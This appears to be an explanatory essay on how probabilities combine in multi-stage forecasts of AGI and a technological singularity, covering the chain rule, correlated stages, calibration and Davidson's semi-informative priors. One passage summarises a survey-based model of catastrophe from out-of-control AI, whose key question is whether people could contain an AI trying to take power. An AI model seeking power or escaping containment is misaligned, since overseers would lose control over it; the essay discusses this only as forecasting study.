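# Probabilities for multi-step technology forecasts and near-term singularity predictions

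## What conjunctive forecasts and near-term singularity predictions are

A conjunctive forecast comes true only if several events all happen. "It will rain on Saturday and the home team will win" is a simple example. A technological singularity is a period in which AI improves itself or other technology so fast that ordinary extrapolation fails. Most predictions of a singularity are also conjunctive, although people tend to state them as one event with one date.

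Such predictions were already widespread when METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Several forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to then produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

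That is two steps. Two more conditions come with them, whether or not anyone spells them out, so the prediction has at least four parts:

- AI automates AI research by about 2028.
- Progress then accelerates enough to carry AI up to expert level everywhere else by 2030.
- No shortage of chips or electric power stops it.
- No government or company halts it.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. AI might take over the research in 2028 and find that each new gain is harder to achieve than the last, so that progress continues at its old pace. The futurist Ramez Naam is skeptical about this kind of self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists computing bottlenecks and regulation among the plausible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in the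 field. Contributors to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, list grid-connection delays, export controls and a war over Taiwan among the factors affecting their estimates.

Forecasters disagree most sharply about whether anyone could halt progress toward a singularity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks that laboratories or governments might act together to slow development, which would lengthen timelines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that competition would keep the work going even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Vinge's prediction still includes the condition that nobody stops development, but he gives that condition a probability close to 100%.

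### Multiplying probabilities

The conjunction rule is the basic constraint on all such forecasts. The probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability of either one, because every future that contains both events also contains each of them. Adding a condition to a forecast can therefore only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

To calculate how far the probability falls, a forecaster needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, give an example in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human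 researchers than give up its automated ones. Their "likely" therefore describes the probability that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 given no slowdown, but the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition.

The chain rule turns a conditional probability into the probability of the whole:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Let A be "nobody deliberately slows AI development in 2027" and B be "a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027". Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 80% and that B has a probability of 60% if A is true. Then P(A and B) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so A and B together are slightly less likely than not, even though both of the probabilities multiplied are above 50%.

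In 80 of 100 imagined futures, nobody slows development, and 48 of those 80 contain the AI researcher. In the other 20, somebody does slow it, and perhaps 2 of those contain the AI researcher. The AI researcher therefore arrives in 50 of the 100 futures. Multiplying 80% by this overall 50% would give 40%, which is too low because the 50% already takes the slowdown futures into account. The chain rule instead multiplies 80% by 60%, the share of no-slowdown futures that contain the AI researcher, which gives 48%. With more than two parts, each new part gets its probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.

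### Dates, medians and modes

A full forecast about timing gives a probability for each year, plus a share for "much later" and "never", adding up to 100%. A single year is a poor summary of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published part of such a forecast in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. His figure for 2027 is 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means by the end of 2027, he puts about 30% on 2028 itself and up to 40% on later dates or never.

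The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. If Clark's 30% for 2028 is spread evenly over the twelve months, the running total crosses 50% around the end of August 2028. The modal date is the single most likely date, and it often falls somewhere else. In this invented distribution the mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2028:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
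|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 5% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Running total | 5% | 20% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 100% |

Note that the forecaster behind this table thinks it three to one *against* the event happening in 2027, the most likely year.

This has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The team later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the team, reported at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, while the mode remained 2027. When the team published new estimates some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, in one case a new median. The team objected in the AI Futures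 Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. With the distribution in the table, a reporter who compared the old mode with the new median would announce a one-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

In this field, the median forecast is usually later than the mode because an arrival date can't be earlier than today but has no upper limit. In October 2025, the Metaculus question on general AI (Anthony, 2020) had a central estimate of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045, which extends less than five years before the estimate and twelve years after it. By late 2026, the central estimate had moved earlier, to April 2030.

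### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high.

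Calibration alone is not enough. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which days to carry an umbrella. Brier's answer was a score that also rewards telling the days apart. In its usual modern form, the Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

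- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. On that scale, a sample of ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but states q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Stating 0% or 100% without being certain therefore worsens the expected score, and the penalty is large when a confident forecast is wrong. For example, a 99% forecast scores 0.98 if the event doesn't happen.

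Singularity predictions are hard to evaluate this way. A 60% forecast that AI research will run without people by the end of 2028 will score 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Neither score can show whether 60% was the right probability, because calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts (those with known outcomes) as one of the field's main weaknesses.

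### Singularity, transformative AI and AGI

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned that it would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and the runaway progress that follows, the singularity, and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

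The term "transformative AI" refers to AI with large effects, however it works internally. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), scholars adopted the term to allow for AI that transforms society without human-level cognitive abilities.

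Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with broad ability, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. Some require the performance of a typical worker, and others that of the best experts. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people.

The number of conditions a forecast has to meet depends on its definitions. For example, a forecast of AI that beats people at *every* task is a conjunction with one condition per task, so its date depends on the task that takes AI the longest to master. A forecast about *most* tasks can come true before AI masters the hardest ones.

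A forecast can also include alternative routes joined by "or", each of which adds to the total probability. Any one of three developments would meet Karnofsky's more detailed definition of transformative AI: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world; AI that could do most of 2016's jobs, or those earning over half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers; or a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself drives the transition. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years and said that the large number of possible paths was important to that view. Vinge's first step also has alternative routes, since superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

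The third difference is which stage of a technology's progress the forecast predicts. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. The last stage depends on everything the first does, plus customers, regulators and infrastructure. After American factories began to electrify, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector, although software spreads far faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Mowshowitz counts six endpoints that people have in mind when they discuss "timelines", from the first AI with some particular capability to the death of everyone on Earth, so two people who both say "2027" may be predicting very different events.

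### Two opposed warnings

Critics of near-term singularity predictions often object to how detailed they are. Each added detail makes a month-by-month scenario of the laboratories, the chip supply and the politics feel more believable, but by the conjunction rule it can only make the whole scenario less probable. Psychologists call the most blatant form of this mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, or than B alone.

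Defenders of such predictions warn in turn that almost any event looks very unlikely once somebody divides it into enough stages and gives each a cautious probability. Ten stages at 70% multiply to less than 3%, while ten at 90% multiply to 35%, and few people can reliably tell a 70% stage from a 90% one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error of reaching a falsely low probability in this way the multiple-stage fallacy. Both warnings are sound as general advice, but they push the estimate in opposite directions, so judging whether a particular forecast is too high or too low requires evidence about its parts and about how well people judge them.

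## How the probability of several events together is calculated

Suppose a forecast has five stages that all have to happen, each with a 90% chance. The chance that all five happen could be anything from 50% to 90%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 59%, which is correct only if the stages are independent, meaning that the outcome of some stages does not change the probability of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out that the probabilities of A and of B do not determine the probability of "A and B", so a forecaster also needs to know how A and B are connected.

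### Upper and lower limits

If each of the five stages fails in 10 of 100 equally likely futures, the probability that all five happen depends on how much those failures overlap. If they all fail in the same 10 futures, all five happen in the other 90, a probability of 90%. If no two stages fail in the same future, the failures affect 50 futures, the most they can, so the probability is 50%, its lowest possible value.

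Under the conjunction rule, the upper limit on the probability that all stages succeed is the probability of the least probable stage. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the stages' chances of failure, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proved a broader version of this lower limit in 1966. He showed that the uncertainty of a conclusion that follows logically from several premises can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

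| Stages | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 5 at 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |

Connections between stages hardly matter when every stage is almost certain. For stages near 50% they matter more than anything else in the calculation.

The chain rule accounts for these connections by using conditional probabilities. These are hard to judge because the forecaster has to imagine that the first four stages have already happened and then estimate how likely the fifth is.

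### Common causes

Stages are often connected because one underlying fact affects all of them. Suppose nobody knows whether today's AI methods can keep improving without a fundamentally new idea. Each of five stages has a 90% chance if they can and a 10% chance if they can't. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely will give every stage 50%, and multiplying the five figures gives about 3%.

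The probability that all five stages happen is just under 30%. This is the average of 0.9⁵, or 59%, in the favorable case and 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, in the unfavorable case. It is almost ten times the figure for independent stages.

The chain rule gives the same result. The first stage has a 50% chance. If it happens, the favorable case becomes 90% likely, so the second stage has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The third stage then has an 89% chance, and the last two have 90% each. The product of these five chances is about 30%. Most of the doubt was about which case is real, and the first success removes most of it, so someone who still gives the fifth stage a 50% chance is counting the same doubt five times.

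Connections can also lower the result. If AI that automates its own research alarms governments into stopping it, success at an early stage makes a later stage less likely. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula that covers both directions for a pair of events:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ√[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation between the events. It is zero if they are independent, positive if they tend to happen together, and negative if one tends to happen without the other. For two stages at 50%, the formula reduces to 0.25 + 0.25ρ. Any two stages in the common-cause example have a correlation of 0.64, so the probability that both happen is 41%. A correlation of −0.64 would give 9%.

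Not every correlation is possible. Events with probabilities of 30% and 20% can't be perfect opposites, because sometimes neither will happen, and putting ρ = −1 into the formula produces a negative probability. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues therefore restrict the result to the limits described above. They also show that moderate uncertainty about the inputs can produce a wide range of results. If A has a probability of 20% to 30%, B has 45% to 50%, and the correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.4, then the probability of both ranges from 5% to 24%. For three or more events, knowing the exact correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all of them happen.

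### How errors accumulate

Suppose a forecast has ten stages, and the correct probability of each is 90%, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole forecast is then about 35%. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% instead gets about 11%. Each stage's estimate is too low by only a ninth, but the product is too low by more than two-thirds. Similarly, an overconfident forecaster who gives each stage 90% when the correct figure is 80% gets 35% instead of 11%.

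Errors in the stage probabilities change the product most when they are all in the same direction. If the correct probability for each of ten stages is 90%, the product is 35%. A forecaster who gives every stage 85% gets 20%, and one who gives every stage 95% gets 60%. A forecaster who gives five stages 85% and the other five 95% gets 34%, because the errors nearly cancel.

Random errors rarely cancel completely, but they accumulate more slowly than shared ones. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) considers a sum of independent contributions of similar size, each with a normally distributed error. With ten contributions, each has to be about three times (the square root of ten) as certain as the total is meant to be. Roughly the same applies when the probabilities of ten stages are multiplied and their errors are small, because logarithms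 turn a product into a sum. If every stage is off by the same proportion in the same direction, however, the factor is about ten instead of three.

Splitting a forecast into more stages therefore improves it only if people judge the stages more accurately than the whole, or at least make errors that aren't all in the same direction. Yudkowsky's complaint about multi-stage estimates is largely that the errors consistently make the probabilities too low.

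### Alternative routes

Multiplying the stages gives the probability that the predicted outcome arrives *by the listed route*. It may also arrive another way. Let X be the outcome and S the event that all the listed stages happen. The law of total probability divides the futures in which X happens into those that contain S and those that don't:

P(X) = P(S) × P(X given S) + P(not S) × P(X given not S)

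If the listed stages are enough to produce the outcome, P(X given S) is 1. The ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%. If the outcome still arrives in a tenth of the futures where at least one stage fails, then P(X) = 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 20%. The same allowance would raise a product of 3% to 13%, and a product of 35% to 41%. The correction matters most for the smallest products, which are also the most likely to persuade a reader that something won't happen.

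The correction can instead lower the estimate if the list omits something necessary, because P(X given S) is then below 1. If the outcome follows in only 70% of the futures that contain all ten stages, the first term falls from 11% to 7.5%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same law to the possibility that an argument is wrong. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. The paper cites a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much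 scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Multi-stage technology forecasts seldom give probabilities as low as one in a billion, but doubts about them are also larger. Suppose the probabilities of the stages multiply to 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the list of stages is badly conceived, in which case the outcome has a 20% chance. The total probability is then about 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. The same doubts would lower an estimate of 99% to about 95%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument makes both very high and very low estimates less extreme.

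Sometimes any one of several alternatives can complete a stage. An example in the encyclopedia article on logic and probability can represent a forecast that needs p and either q or r. In 11 possible futures, p fails in one, q in two and r in two. If all three were necessary, the forecast could fail in as many as five futures. Because it needs only one of q and r, it fails only where p fails or where q and r both fail, which is at most three futures. Vinge's several routes to superhuman intelligence are alternatives in this sense, and each one weakens the case for treating any particular invention as a required stage.

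The chance that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds equals the sum of their separate chances only if no two can succeed together. For ten routes with a 10% chance each, the total is 100% in that case, 65% if the routes are independent, and 10% if a single discovery determines whether they all succeed. An advocate can make almost anything look inevitable by listing many routes and giving each a slightly generous probability, just as multiplying cautious estimates for many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely.

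### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

People are often unsure what probability to give a stage. For a single event, this uncertainty doesn't change the forecast. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should say 50%, and would win a bet on that event just as often as someone who was sure of 50%.

The mean probability that two stages both occur depends on whether the uncertainties about them are connected. Suppose each stage's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the uncertainties are independent, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, which equals 50% × 50%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is always the product of their means. If both probabilities depend on the same unknown figure, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%.

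This problem arises in practice in the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. Two identical pumps may fail independently, but if engineers don't know the failure rate of that type of pump, any error in their estimate applies to both. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, expresses the effect as E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X). The mean of the squared failure probability exceeds the square of its mean by the variance, which measures how spread out the possible values are. In the example above, the variance is 0.16, the difference between 25% and 41%. The five-stage common-cause example shows the same effect on a larger scale.

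Even independent uncertainties change the spread of possible answers. Suppose that each of five stages independently has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The mean product across the 32 possible combinations is 3%, but half of the combinations give less than 0.1%. The one combination with 90% at every stage gives 59% and accounts for more than half of the mean. The median is far below the mean because one low stage is enough to make the product small.

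In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used this asymmetry to explain why humanity has found no sign of alien civilizations. Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long civilizations last. Using a single best guess for each factor often produces a large number, which raises the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of where all these civilizations are.

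The paper begins with a simplified case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at any one star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When the authors instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. Because the factors were drawn independently, the mean is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, but it now averages many nearly empty galaxies with a few crowded ones.

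With ranges based on current science, the mean is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, while the median is 0.32. The model gives a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. Most of that chance comes from ignorance about how easily life begins. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance is still 41%. The paper treats the factors as uncorrelated but checks two possible links between them, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions. Neither makes much difference.

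In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the method to a six-stage model of catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. In a survey, 42 people from online communities interested in the subject gave a probability for each stage. Multiplying the typical answers for each stage gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking each stage's figure from a randomly chosen respondent. More than half of these forecasts were below 3%, and the essay's best estimate is 1.6%.

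The 1.6% estimate is too low as a summary of the survey because it is a geometric mean of odds, which very low values pull down strongly. If half of all possible worlds have a risk of 50% and half have 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3%, yet catastrophe would happen in 25% of those worlds. The ordinary mean of Bates's artificial forecasts is 9.65%. In 7.6% of them, the risk is above 35%, and those forecasts alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

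Mixing the answers at random also removes the correlations between each respondent's answers. If one respondent gives 10% for all six stages and another gives 99%, their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Drawing each stage from either person at random produces a mean below 3%, because most draws combine low answers from one with high answers from the other. Bates acknowledged that the method is fragile when stages are correlated. Multiplying each actual respondent's own six answers gave a mean of about 17%. The 1.6% also depended heavily on outliers, since dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

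The Fermi question is about 100 billion stars that all share the same unknown factors. If life is unlikely to begin around one star, it is unlikely to begin around the others too, so uncertainty about the factors makes an empty galaxy much more likely. But a technology forecast, such as whether AI research will run without people by 2028, has only one trial, so its probability is the mean of the possible values, however widely they are spread. The spread still shows which stages are the ones where better evidence would change the forecast most. In Bates's survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

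### What calculation cannot settle

The US nuclear regulator's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers (parameter uncertainty), about how the parts fit together (model uncertainty), and about what the analysis leaves out (completeness uncertainty). In a multi-stage forecast, these are uncertainties about the stage probabilities, the connections between stages, and any missing stages or alternative routes.

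A simulation can use a range of probabilities for each stage to calculate a range for the final probability, but analysts must first choose the stage ranges. Reactor engineers can often base theirs on the failure records of pumps and valves. Forecasters of automated research have no comparable record, because no laboratory has yet fully automated its own research. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that when uncertainty comes mainly from missing knowledge, people can mistake the precision of a calculated probability for accuracy. For example, a forecast of 11.3% may be the product of ten guesses, each of which could be off by ten percentage points.

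Two forecasters can agree on the probability of each stage and still disagree tenfold about the probability that all of them happen. If both give each of five stages a 50% chance, one can reach 3% by treating the stages as independent and the other 30% by assuming they share a common cause, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Whether the stages share a common cause is a question about AI and the institutions that build it.

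## Whether a prediction for the next few years needs extreme confidence

Someone who says "AGI could arrive within two years" may think there is a 10% chance of it, may think the odds are even (a median date two years away), or may be almost certain. Only the last belief is extremely confident, but critics often respond to all three in the same way.

The claims imply very different hazard rates (the chance that an event happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet). If the hazard rate is the same every year, a 10% chance within two years implies a rate of about 5% a year, which puts the median date thirteen years away, around 2040. A median two years away requires a rate of 29% a year, and a 99% chance within two years requires 90%.

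Whether any of these rates is reasonable depends on the prior probability (the probability before considering AI progress) and how much the evidence about AI should change that probability.

### Seventy years without AGI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely someone should think another sunrise is if they know only that the sun has risen every day so far. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) begins by applying Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, to AGI. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

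Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule of succession treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The rule initially gives equal weight to every value of that chance between 0 and 1. After n failures and no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

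AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After seventy years without AGI, the rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance that AGI arrives within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. The yearly probability falls slightly with each year without AGI, because each one suggests that the task is harder.

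### How strong the evidence has to be

Evidence changes a probability by multiplying its odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1/72 means odds of 1 to 71. If an observation is eight times as likely when AGI is less than a year away as when it isn't, the odds become 8 to 71, or a probability of 10%. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to reach each probability from Laplace's starting point.

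| Probability to reach | AGI within one year | AGI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 71 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 99% | 7,000 to 1 | 3,500 to 1 |

Raising a prediction's probability from 10% to 50% takes evidence that is 9 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes further evidence with a ratio of 99 to 1. So whatever the prior, reaching 99% takes evidence almost 900 times as strong as reaching 10% does.

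Evidence of 36 to 1 is hard to find because the alternative to "within two years" includes "in three years" and "in five years", and most of what we can observe today would look much the same in those cases. Laplace's rule gives 2.7% for the next two years and 12.3% for the next ten, so even a proof that AGI will arrive within ten years would raise the two-year probability only to 2.7/12.3, or 22%. Raising it to 50% would take a proof that AGI will arrive within about four years.

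Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Some moved their dates earlier after METR's November 2026 estimate. If they did so because of the estimate, their new dates add little further evidence. Someone who counts the estimate and the revisions as 3 to 1 each will multiply them to get 9 to 1, when the two together may be worth barely more than 3 to 1.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

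Laplace's rule poorly describes what people should have expected in 1956. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The choice between months and years hardly matters now, since monthly trials give 12.5% for the next ten years and yearly trials give 12.3%. But the initial 50% still makes today's figures too high.

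Davidson solves this problem by choosing the first-trial probability using common sense and the history of other technologies, which is why he calls the results "semi-informative". If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). This formula assumes one imaginary success, as in Laplace's rule. Davidson also tries other values, which change how quickly failures lower the estimate. Seventy failures reduce a first-trial probability of 1/2 to 1/72, but reduce one of 1/300 only to 1/370. So if someone expected AGI to be hard from the start, its absence so far should lower their estimate only slightly.

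Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with several kinds of achievement. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build took a median of 75 years, although the list includes only successes. Developments that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson considers all these comparisons weak, and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. This estimate implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research and, as of the end of 2020, about a 4% chance by 2036.

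The start date can also change the result:

| Start of the effort to build AGI | AGI by 2036, if the first-trial probability is 1/300 | AGI by 2036, if it is 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 1956 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 1650 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The argument for starting in 2000 is that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, and the argument for starting in 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work. But technology advanced far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about 3%.

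Changing the trial unit has a larger effect. If a trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research done so far, the central estimate doubles to 8%, because AI research has grown faster than research in general. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, the estimate rises to 15%. Computing was becoming cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so Davidson expected many such trials by 2036. Part of the increase to 15% comes from giving more weight to a late start date.

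Combining the three units, with a small allowance for AGI being impossible, gives Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Spread evenly over sixteen years, 8% is about 0.5% a year, or 1% over two years. Raising that two-year chance to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 to 1, and raising it to 50% requires about 95 to 1. Both ratios are nearly three times those required under Laplace's rule.

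A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, and called the framework useless. Nobody can observe the chance of building AGI in 1956, but the number can be restated as an answer to a more natural question, such as how likely a serious scientific field is to achieve one of its central aims within a century. Davidson argues that research doesn't have to literally consist of separate trials, as long as the framework produces a reasonable spread of dates. People can still disagree widely about what is reasonable, as the range from 1% to 18% shows.

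Davidson also tests a version of the model in which AGI requires completing several independent tasks, each of unknown difficulty. This makes success very unlikely in the first few decades, but Davidson keeps the probability of success within the first hundred years the same, so the probability lost from the early decades moves to later ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% for a single task to 5.4% for two tasks and 6.9% for a hundred.

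The rise depends on assuming only that at least one task was unfinished in 2020. Someone who knew that several independent tasks remained would get a lower figure. The fact that AGI needs many things therefore doesn't show that it is far away, because most of them may already exist.

Davidson acknowledges that the framework's near-term probabilities were too high for 2021, because the framework ignores how far AI systems were from AGI then. It also ignores all the progress since, which should raise the estimate. A forecaster should update the prior on both.

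### The burden of proof

Many people feel that a claim as wild as imminent AGI needs exceptionally good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to turn this feeling into a probability. When a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, listeners think of all the startups that didn't become Google. That comparison gives them a low prior, which the founder needs strong evidence to overcome. Karnofsky looks for comparisons that would give forecasts of transformative AI a similarly low prior.

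Karnofsky thinks this may be the most important century in history, but if there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, the prior probability that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He replies that this century is visibly unusual even without considering AI. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history combined.

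Another comparison is with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, while AI that could do all the human work needed to advance science and technology might raise growth to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky replies that growth has accelerated over the longer run of history, and that if this acceleration continued, it would produce explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He adds Davidson's result as a third comparison and concludes that no enormous burden of proof remains. In 2021 he estimated the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

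In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco checked these estimates against three of the reports they were based on. The reports gave 8%, 18% and 25% for 2036, so "more than 10%" was a fair reading.

Karnofsky's argument gives much less support to someone who expects AGI within two years. He was defending forecasts that covered several decades, and he said the economic comparison made him especially skeptical of arrival by 2036 or earlier. A 10% chance over the fifteen years to 2036 is about 0.7% a year. A median two years away requires an annual probability about forty times as high, so a forecaster who starts from Karnofsky's figures needs evidence since 2021 to justify the difference. A 10% chance within two years requires an annual probability only about seven times as high.

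### Denying it is also a forecast

Defenders of near-term predictions reply that being 99% sure AGI *won't* arrive is a confident claim too. How confident it is depends on the period. The table shows the probability of AGI from the end of 2026, before considering any evidence about current systems:

| Period | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4% | 0.3% |
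| 2 years | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 years | 9% | 1.9% |
| 17 years | 19% | 4.4% |

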